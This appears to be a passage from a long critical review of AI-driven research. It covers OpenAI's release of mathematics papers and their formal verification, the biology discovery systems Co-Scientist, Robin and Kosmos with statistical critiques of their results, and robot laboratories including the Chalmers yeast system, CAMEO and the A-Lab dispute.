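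A result can also matter a great deal without containing a new idea. The same review rates the zeta function result as unprecedented in significance but low in originality, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Such judgements have to come from people who know the field, and missing references make the task harder. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warn in *oai-math-revised* that the manuscripts can be difficult to follow and have incomplete citations.

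DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go much further and call the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem when others read, criticise and generalise it, and absorb it into their own work. That process depends on human attention, which is scarce, and they think posting a result is different from submitting it to that process.

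Their argument is strong on understanding but weaker on truth. Nobody learns from a proof that nobody has digested, but when a statement is nine lines long and uses standard definitions, a reader can have good grounds for believing it before anyone has absorbed the 199-page paper. Friedman takes a middle position in *Proofs and Prompts*. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and does not consider that he knows them until he has studied the proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that mathematicians have always relied to some extent on other people's checking, because no researcher can personally verify every result.

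### Who does the checking

A formal proof changes what people have to check.

| Task | Main theorem proved in Lean | No Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors in the argument | The kernel does this | Specialists read every step |
| Confirm the statement | Someone compares the code with the paper | Specialists read the statement and its definitions |
| Rule out technical loopholes | Someone compiles the code, lists its axioms and runs a second kernel | Does not arise |
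| Judge novelty and interest | Specialists | Specialists |

The tasks in the second column are usually much quicker, but somebody still has to do them. The Xena blog reported on 12 November that nobody had done them for many of OpenAI's papers, although its author saw no reason to expect failures. Compiling can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, so the company lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

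Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a check of the website's own work, covering 26 Lean files behind pages that describe a theorem as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages overstated what the files prove. Kernels don't check whether a page describes a proof accurately. The site is small, and its error rate may not carry over to OpenAI's papers.

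Papers without Lean code have to be checked by reading them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of an earlier set of research-level proofs, describes correctness as hard to establish without expert review. The company's notes on the October release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". An error in one paper can also carry over into others that depend on it. The manuscript on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues listed both results as unconfirmed four days after the release.

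About 400 of the papers have no Lean code. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, which is optimistic for a long paper, checking them all would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. Leech and colleagues estimate the computing cost of an average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI itself had revised 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three by 9 October, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny and would fix errors or withdraw papers it couldn't fix.

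Volunteers do much of the remaining work. Nellore and colleagues set up a public site where students, professors and enthusiasts can rewrite the manuscripts, and asked for reviewers in each field. Nine prominent mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, advised OpenAI on how to release the results. Their group, AGMAI, takes no payment and has no power over the company's decisions. But the Chinese outlet 金融界 reports that an association for the protection of human mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, arguing that nobody had asked for these papers.

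In August, people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts for the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean. The October release was about 70 times larger and left more of the formalising and rewriting to readers.

One remedy is to have models formalise the remaining papers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI's role, but fear that a rush to formalise everything would more likely do lasting damage than good. A bad definition in a shared library can change the meaning of every later theorem that uses it, and the kernel would still accept them all.

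## Discovery platforms in biology: AI co-scientist, Robin and Kosmos

A claim about a drug has to be tested in cells, animals or patients, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. These tests take time, so when a system proposes hundreds of ideas in biology, people can probably test only a few. Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, uses debates between language models to prioritise hypotheses for testing. Robin proposes an experiment, people run it, and Robin analyses the data and proposes more. Kosmos searches an existing dataset for discoveries.

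| | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A research goal | The name of a disease | A research objective and a dataset |
| Output | Ranked hypotheses and research plans | Drug candidates, an experiment and its analysis | Three or four reports |
| Substrate | Text, databases and some specialised models | Text, and data from experiments that people run | Text, code and the dataset |
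| What steers it | Models' reviews and debates, plus scientists' comments | Models' rankings, then laboratory data | The results of its own analyses and literature searches |
| Main paper | *Nature*, May 2026 | *Nature*, May 2026 | Preprint, November 2025 |

*Nature* published the first two papers on the same day, 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that ran on Gemini 2.0 in the published experiments:

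1. A scientist writes the research goal and any constraints. A supervisor agent turns this into a plan and assigns the work.
2. A generation agent searches the web and proposes hypotheses, some of them through simulated debates between experts.
3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review discards obvious failures. Later reviews search the literature and test the assumptions behind the hypothesis one by one.
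4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. Highly ranked ones go through a debate of several turns, and the rest get a single comparison.
5. An evolution agent combines, repairs or simplifies the best hypotheses. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea.
6. A meta-review agent summarises the patterns in the reviews and debates, and the software adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

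The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200 and gains or loses points after each match. In the standard version, the software first calculates the score that hypothesis A should expect against hypothesis B, and then updates A's rating:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings before the match, $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $K$ sets how far a rating can move.

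Suppose $K$ is 32 and the judge compares a new hypothesis about a leukaemia drug, rated 1200, with an established one rated 1400. The new hypothesis has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{0.5}) \approx 0.24$. If the judge prefers it, its rating rises by $32 \times (1 - 0.24)$ to about 1224, and the established hypothesis drops to about 1376. If the judge prefers the established hypothesis, the ratings change by only about eight points, because that result was expected.

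A language model decides the match result, $S_A$, so the rating measures that model's preference. The formula uses no data from cells or patients. One hypothesis gains the points that another loses, so the average rating of a fixed pool stays at 1200 even if every hypothesis in it is false.

### What the ratings are worth

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced late in a run had higher ratings than the early ones. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as self-improvement. But the meta-review agent passes points from earlier debates to the other agents, and the evolution agent builds on the winning hypotheses, so some of the rise may come from learning what the judge rates highly. ScientistTwo's papers showed a similar pattern, with scores that rose a lot from the reviewer inside the loop and barely at all from the one outside it.

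Co-Scientist had a much narrower lead in a small blind test with human experts. The experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. The experts also gave it the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say larger studies are necessary.

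Their ablations are more informative about the reviewing. Web search made the reflection agent much better at recognizing ideas that were already in print, lowering its average novelty score for them from 6.14 to 2.38 out of 10. Search barely helped it judge whether an answer was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.643 to 0.651. AUC is the chance that a reviewer scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. That test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a current model would presumably do better.

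### Co-Scientist's laboratory results

In the main tests, researchers looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They measured each drug's IC50, the concentration that cuts cell growth by half, so a lower number means a more potent drug. They used four leukaemia cell lines and, as a control, TK6, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells. In another experiment, researchers looked for ways to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring, in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells.

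| Experiment | Who chose what to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, earlier evidence allowed | Oncologists picked 5 drugs from the 30 top-ranked | 3 of 5 inhibited the cells |
| Leukaemia, no earlier evidence allowed | Experts picked 3 drugs from a ranked list | 1 of 3 inhibited the cells |
| Leukaemia, drug combinations | The team tested 7 combinations that Co-Scientist proposed | 5 worked synergistically in one cell line and 3 in another, with 2 in both |
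| Liver fibrosis | Experts picked 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs for 2 of the 3 reduced fibrosis without harming the cells |

A combination is synergistic if the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict.

The only success in the second row was KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein involved in cell stress. This is the most interesting leukaemia result because Co-Scientist had instructions to avoid drugs with previous preclinical evidence for the disease. The system found that others had already explored the protein in leukaemia, but not with KIRA6, and rated its idea as moderately novel.

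| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, however, it took a much higher concentration of the drug to slow the cancer cells than to slow the control cells, so a patient whose leukaemia behaved like those lines would be a poor candidate for it. The result supports a narrow hypothesis about one kind of leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best on primitive, stem-like cancer cells.

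Binimetinib, one of the drugs in the first row, shows that a drug can perform well in a cell test without being an effective treatment. Its IC50 was as low as 2 nanomolar in leukaemia cells and much higher in the control cells. But doctors had already tried it alone in a phase II trial, and it did little for the patients, who had a particular mutation and leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease instead, which may be reasonable, but the cell test can't show whether it is.

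Researchers also asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes spread between species of bacteria, which they had already worked out but not published. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. This is a good kind of test because the experiments came first, so the ranking could not influence them. But it covers only one question, chosen and worded by people who knew the answer.

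The leukaemia study needed under an hour of an expert's time to set the goal and about three hours to choose the candidates. Because the system requires so little expert time, a laboratory could find it worthwhile even if most of its suggestions failed.

In August 2026, Google extended the system to work with experimental equipment and write papers (Schmidgall, 2026, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). Using a semi-automated reactor, the extended system designed a safer way to make a MXene, a type of layered material. The product shares key structural features with the intended material, but its atomic structure still needs confirmation. In biology, the system predicted how engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. Google DeepMind (2026) presents Co-Scientist as a partner for researchers,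 and in all the *Nature* experiments experts helped decide what to test in the laboratory.

### Robin: experiments that people run

Robin comes from FutureHouse, the laboratory behind PaperQA2. The system combines two literature agents based on PaperQA2, called Crow and Falcon, with Finch, an agent that writes and runs data-analysis code (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

Robin takes the name of a disease, reads about it, and lists ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model compares these proposals in pairs, and the test from the winning proposal becomes the experiment. Robin then proposes 30 drugs, Falcon writes a report on each, and the language model compares 300 of the 435 possible pairs. A statistical model fits a score to each drug from all the comparisons at once, whereas Elo updates scores after each comparison. The ranking still depends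 on the language model's judgments.

The team based the judge's instructions on comparisons by human experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. The judge gave the same verdict on a repeated comparison 88 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the experts, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

The disease in the main test was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more. The work then went through two rounds:

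1. Researchers tested the five top-ranked candidates. One of them, Y-27632, increased swallowing.
2. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. Finch found that a gene for exporting fats from the cell, *ABCA1*, was three times as active. Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and researchers tested ten. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, did best.

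Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the first round included ten drugs, not five.

In each test, the researchers treated cells with a drug for an hour, added beads that glow once swallowed, and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells received only the solvent. Robin had recommended fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to what the eye has to clear, but the researchers used beads because they already had them on hand.

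Finch calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold over the control, while a human analysis of the same data gave 1.75-fold. Both found an increase, so ripasudil remains a hit, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Analysts have to decide which signals come from single, living cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that such choices can affect the conclusion. The human analyst also subtracted the background glow, but this made little difference, so it doesn't explain the gap.

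The claim that ripasudil beat Y-27632 has another weakness. The cells received ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, so the higher dose could explain some or all of the difference. Ghareeb and colleagues say that ranking the drugs definitively would require testing more doses and longer treatment.

The idea was also less original than "first AI-generated discovery" might suggest. Y-27632 and ripasudil both block the same family of enzymes, and Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 helps cells from human donors engulf material. Robin's contribution was to connect this with dry macular degeneration and then find ripasudil, an approved eye drug that acts in the same way. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers agree that it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling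 move by the Go program AlphaGo. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses in both *Nature* papers "largely straightforward".

The *Nature* version adds tests in primary human retinal cells, which come from donors rather than a long-established cell line. Rodriques and colleagues also report a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. To their knowledge, nobody had suggested that mechanism before. Neither drug has been through a trial for this disease, and either would have to pass preclinical and clinical tests before becoming a treatment.

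### Kosmos: twelve hours with a dataset

Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) is a system from Edison Scientific, a company that shares several researchers with FutureHouse. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset, and Kosmos works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to a data-analysis agent and a literature agent. It stores summaries of the results in a structured record, which the developers call a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code per run.

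At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Every statement links to a paper or to the notebook with the relevant code. As in data-to-paper, the links show where a statement came from but not whether it is right.

To measure Kosmos's accuracy, the developers gave expert scientists 102 statements from three of its reports, without the code or papers behind them. The experts ran their own analyses or searched the literature, then marked each statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find support for it, and as refuted if they got a different result. This is a demanding check because Kosmos's reasoning couldn't influence the experts.

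| Type of statement | Supported | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos was least accurate in its synthesis statements, which interpret results. About four in ten were wrong, although these are often the statements a reader most wants to use. The sample included only 19 of them, so the true rate of support could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent.

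In one of the paper's seven discoveries, Kosmos looked for proteins that affect scarring of the heart, using a method that treats inherited differences in protein levels as a natural experiment. It identified 32 proteins. A human analysis found 31 of the same ones, with almost identical effect sizes, and both ranked SOD2 first. The human team had told Kosmos which software packages to use, so the agreement shows that it could carry out a known procedure on the same data. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant might change SOD2 levels by disrupting a particular binding site, but databases predict no such site at that position. Laboratory tests of the SOD2 prediction were still in progress at the time of the paper.

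Another run correctly found that chemical levels in cooled mouse brains fit a particular energy-saving process. Kosmos also ruled out a rival explanation, but no analysis of this data could justify that, because the data recorded only the amounts of each chemical at one moment. Settling the question would take measurements over time.

The developers also say that one run does the equivalent of about six months of a scientist's work. That figure, 6.14 months, is the average of seven estimates by collaborating research groups. A second estimate allows 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. With 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, this gives

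$$\frac{1500 \times 0.25 + 166 \times 2}{174} \approx 4.1 \text{ months,}$$

where 174 is the number of working hours in a month. This calculation counts effort and ignores whether it was useful. If Kosmos read another 1,500 irrelevant papers, the estimate would rise by two months.

### Checking Kosmos against random genes

In *When AI Does Science* (November 2025), Nusrat and Nusrat tested Kosmos's claims on three public datasets about radiation. For each claim, they built a null model, which shows what results to expect by chance. For a claim that certain genes predicted an outcome, they checked how often randomly chosen genes predicted it at least as well.

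| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the p53 protein | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Not supported |
| The gene *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation switches off one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 breast cancer lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
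| The gene *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation switches on another group | Correlation of 0.70 in the same lines | 0.39% | Supported |
| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients, where 0.5 is guessing | 1.66% by concordance, 37.4% by size of effect | Ambiguous |

The first claim should never have been reported as a finding. Four cell lines can be put in 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. Even a perfect result would therefore arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. These data could not have settled the hypothesis, although Nusrat and Nusrat call it refuted.

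The verdict on *CDO1* may be too favourable. A rate of 0.39 percent means that 39 of the 10,000 random genes matched or beat it. If Kosmos found the gene by searching the whole dataset for strong correlations, it would be bound to find some this strong. The null model shows that *CDO1* is unusual among genes, but it doesn't account for a search that picks out unusual genes. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data Kosmos had analysed, and a new set of cell lines would be a much better test.

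The prostate result is an example of a common problem in cancer research. Many genes track how fast cells divide, so a random set of genes often predicts the course of the disease to some extent. The twelve genes ranked patients by risk better than most random sets did, but the difference in risk they implied was typical of random sets.

These tests needed only public data and a few lines of statistics, and Kosmos could run them itself. If its loop had included a null model test, Kosmos would probably have dropped the first claim before anyone read it.

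### Can a model tell which ideas are good?

Co-Scientist and Robin both depend on a model to choose among ideas before anyone tests them. The largest study of such judgements so far suggests that models choose badly without special training. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models and agents propose hypotheses for the research questions behind recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then invited the scientists who wrote those preprints to rate the proposals on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them, and 6,749 did.

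No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality tested. The models mostly scored everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Bao and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would prefer, which is close to the choice made in a tournament.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
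| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Model trained on scientists' ratings (biology) | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, and human referees at scientific conferences agreed with one another on 61 percent of pairs. The second row suggests that Robin's developers were right to base their judge on expert comparisons.

Bao and colleagues' judges scored each idea separately and didn't debate, so the results don't apply directly to Co-Scientist. Scientists are also an imperfect standard, because they were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own and valued a high chance of success over novelty. A model that learned their preferences perfectly would also learn these tendencies.

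The study also found that every model was less likely than the human authors to generate hypotheses that something has no effect. These hypotheses matter in medicine because showing that a treatment doesn't work can spare patients from it.

Expert ratings of untested ideas can also mislead. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up an earlier study in which experts had rated a model's ideas for language-technology research as more novel than other experts' ideas. In the follow-up, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's earlier lead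 disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Experiments in biology often take longer than this, so pursuing a highly rated idea that fails in practice can waste even more time.

### What a laboratory result validates

The Co-Scientist and Robin papers offer laboratory results as evidence that the systems work. These results provide some support, because a laboratory test is independent in a way that a debate between models is not. How persuasively a hypothesis is written doesn't affect how cells respond. KIRA6 and ripasudil could both have had no effect, and if the systems produced only plausible nonsense, one would expect fewer successes from so few attempts.

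But the tests cover a small and carefully chosen part of the output. Oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked leukaemia drugs, and three worked. If the other 25 had been tested too, anywhere from 3 to 28 of the 30 could have worked. In the second, smaller leukaemia test, one of three attempts succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

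The study also had no baseline for these rates. Many compounds slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish, so drugs that the oncologists chose without Co-Scientist might have done equally well. The tournament's main purpose is to identify the hypotheses that are more likely to be true, but the team didn't test low-ranked candidates, so the results can't show whether a high Elo rating does this.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an experiment-ready hypothesis for a broader scientific discovery. Zitnik writes that laboratories have confirmed several such findings, but that evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". Robin has completed that loop for one disease in two rounds.

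The sceptical reply therefore seems right about the systems, but it doesn't undermine the individual findings. KIRA6 slows the growth of KG-1a cells, and ripasudil makes retinal cells swallow more beads. These successes also show that experts can find useful candidates on the systems' lists. To learn whether the ranking helps, a laboratory would have to test high-ranked, low-ranked and expert-chosen drugs together, without telling the analysts which are which. For a search like the leukaemia one, that would mean testing a few dozen more drugs in a standard cell test.

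## Robot laboratories: the Chalmers robot scientist, CAMEO and A-Lab

People ran the laboratory tests of ideas from Co-Scientist and Robin. In a robot laboratory, machines mix the samples, run the experiment and take the measurements, so a program can test its own ideas and use the results to choose the next test.

Ross King's robot Adam proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes long before language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains that biologists knew yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. Adam began work at the end of 2005. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a search for similar gene sequences to propose candidate genes, then grew yeast to test them. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, it could start about 1,000 experiments and make over 200,000 observations a day. Its successor Eve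 looks for drugs, and *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* credits it with finding new drug candidates against one form of malaria. King's robots logged their hypotheses, and where each one came from, in machine-readable form. Ding and colleagues say this made every claim auditable from the start.

### How the Chalmers system works

Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, announced a new version of Eve on 30 September for Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. It adds language models and automated reasoning. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, give the details:

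1. A logic-learning program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for rules that describe groups of strains, each with one gene deleted. One rule picks out strains that tolerate lithium badly.
2. A regression links 390 of these rules to the levels of amino acids that another laboratory had measured in the strains. The strains that tolerate lithium badly tend to contain less arginine, for example, so feeding yeast arginine should help it to withstand lithium. This step produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
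3. GPT-4o writes several experimental plans for a chosen hypothesis, and a second agent picks the best. A person checks that the plan is safe. A third agent turns it into instructions for the machines, and if these fail a check against the original hypothesis, the system regenerates them up to three times.
4. Robots fill a plate of small wells, Eve grows yeast in them for 20 hours while an instrument tracks the growth, and a mass spectrometer then measures the chemicals inside the cells.
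5. A statistical program tests whether the amino acid changed the effect of the stress.

The language models have a fairly small role here. The hypotheses come from data, not from the models. The models also don't decide whether a hypothesis passed, so the final verdict is much more independent of them than the outcome of Co-Scientist's debates is. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that fixed rules could have replaced the models in some steps, but development would have taken longer.

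### Seven predictions and one follow-up

The system tested seven hypotheses from its list and then an eighth, which it derived from the results of an earlier test. Each experiment included a control, an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the stress. An effect counts as specific if the control does not produce it to the same degree.

| Supplement and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Measured effect | Did the supplement build up in the cells? | Specific? |
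|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Not clearly | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | Not clearly | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | Unclear | No |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear effect | Yes | No |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect | Yes | No |
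| Aminoadipate, formic acid (follow-up) | Higher | Higher | No, the level fell | Yes |

The effect on resistance matched the prediction in three of the eight experiments. Only the first, on arginine and caffeine, also met the other two conditions. The paper's summary table differs from its text in two places. The summary table lists glutamine as building up in the cells, but according to the text, it did not. The summary table also reverses the signs for glutamate and formic acid. The table above has "unclear" in the fourth column for glutamine, and its third row follows the paper's text.

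Five of the first seven experiments found a statistically significant interaction between the supplement and the stress, and Brunnsåker and colleagues say that several of these were previously unknown. But the controls also had significant effects in all seven experiments, although the system had chosen them because it expected no link. Alanine, the control in the experiment on glutamate and formic acid, increased growth under the acid by 486 percent and almost cancelled the damage. If amino acids affect stressed yeast this often, finding an interaction is weak evidence that the system chooses its hypotheses well. The direction of the effect is a better test, and only two of the five significant interactions went the predicted way, which is about what guessing would achieve. However, five cases are too few to rule out a modest ability to predict the direction.

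Even the most successful result needs some care. Arginine made caffeine more harmful by 19 percent per millimolar, on top of what the two did separately. At 5 millimolar this comes to

$$1 - 0.81^5 \approx 0.65,$$

or 65 percent less growth. The same amount of alanine reduced growth by 32 percent. Arginine clearly did more, but the control was supposed to do nothing.

Each condition had about ten separate cultures, which is decent replication for this kind of work. Each hypothesis had its own plate, so the replicates mainly control for differences between wells. Repeating the experiment on another day or in another laboratory would give stronger evidence that the effect is general.

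### A hypothesis from the system's own data

The eighth experiment matters most for judging whether the system can use its results to form new hypotheses. Glutamate had not behaved as predicted under formic acid, but the mass spectrometer had measured the chemicals inside the cells. A regression on those data identified chemicals whose levels varied with growth in the acid. The system chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical the laboratory had in stock, and predicted that adding it would help. This hypothesis then went through the same planning and testing as the others.

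Growth under formic acid was 7 percent higher per millimolar of aminoadipate than the separate effects of the two chemicals would predict. Brunnsåker and colleagues call this a partial rescue and the first demonstration that aminoadipate gives yeast resistance to formic acid. They warn, however, that both chemicals are highly toxic on their own. If the acid has already stopped most of the growth, aminoadipate can reduce it only a little further, and the statistics can make this look like protection. According to the summary table, the level of aminoadipate inside the cells also fell, although the hypothesis required it to rise. The proposed reason for the growth result may therefore be wrong, even though the prediction about growth was right.

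The system evaluated a ninth hypothesis, that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, without a new experiment. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the database already held the relevant measurements, and they showed no such effect. The system could then give the hypothesis a low priority. This is a benefit of recording every result, including failures, in a form that a program can search.

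The paper says that the workflow is not fully automated, although the university's headline says the system works "autonomously". People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, carried files between computers that were not networked, and reviewed each plan for safety. They also defined the kinds of hypothesis the system could consider. Most of this is routine work that doesn't influence the results, and Brunnsåker and colleagues expect better robotics to remove much of it. King says in the announcement that people remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the broader meaning of the results.

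### CAMEO: each measurement chooses the next

*On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* (Kusne, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop that ran many more times. CAMEO searched for a better material for phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a material between a glassy and a crystalline state. The two states should interact with light as differently as possible, as measured by the difference in their optical band gaps.

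The researchers started with a wafer that carried 177 different mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium. CAMEO's working hypothesis was a phase map, which shows the crystal structure to expect for each mixture. In every cycle it did the following:

1. It ranked the possible maps by how well they fitted the data so far.
2. It chose the sample whose measurement would teach it most and aimed the X-ray beam of a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, at that sample.
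3. Meanwhile, a human expert calculated the sample's band-gap difference from optical data that the team had recorded in advance.
4. It added both results to its data and revised the map.

Once the map had mostly stopped changing, CAMEO searched for the best material, concentrating on the boundaries between crystal structures, where properties often change sharply. It found the best sample on its 19th measurement, after about 10 hours, whereas measuring all 177 would have taken more than 90 hours. The new material, GST467, had a band-gap difference of 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for a standard memory material.

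The live run seems to have been lucky. When the researchers simulated 100 runs on the completed data, CAMEO came within 1 percent of the best value in its first 20 measurements in only 31 percent of them. The best standard method did so in 10 percent. Most of CAMEO's advantage came from the optical data, which indicated early on where the boundaries lay.

ChatBattery's laboratory test comes only at the end, so a failure would show that the candidate was bad but would be too late to redirect the search. When an X-ray pattern differs from CAMEO's prediction, CAMEO updates its map and may measure a different part of the wafer next, so an early error wastes one measurement instead of the whole project.

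The check that steered CAMEO's search couldn't also serve as a fresh test of the result, so its discovery needed further checks. The researchers reproduced GST467's properties on several wafers, examined its structure with an electron microscope and built a memory device from it that survived at least 30,000 switching cycles. CAMEO had an easier task than a full robot laboratory would, because all the samples already existed and it never had to make a material or work out whether it had made the right one.

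### The A-Lab dispute

That second problem caused trouble for A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Calculations by the Materials Project, a public database, and Google DeepMind identified compounds that should be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and took an X-ray pattern, which software analysed to estimate how much of the product was the target compound. If the estimate was below half, the system used what it had learned about the reactions to plan another recipe. This process improved the yield for nine targets,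 including six that the initial recipes had failed to produce at all.

The system used the X-ray patterns, which require interpretation, to determine whether it had succeeded. X-rays scatter from the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles. To identify a substance, software adjusts a model of a crystal structure until the calculated peaks match the measured ones, a method called Rietveld refinement. But a good match doesn't prove that the model is right, because different structures can produce almost the same pattern.

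Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argued that this had happened throughout the project. In a crystal that contains both sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, the sodium and potassium atoms can share the same set of positions at random, in any proportion. A computer model that must assign each atom a fixed position can only describe an orderly arrangement, which looks like a different compound. If the two kinds of atom scatter X-rays about equally, the X-ray pattern may not show which arrangement the powder has.

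Leeman and colleagues examined 43 claimed compounds, including two that A-Lab's developers had obtained with extra work by hand, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the ordered compounds A-Lab had set out to make. In other cases, a mixture of known substances explained the pattern better. They also criticised the form of the test, arguing that the analyst must check whether something already known would fit the pattern as well as the new compound does.

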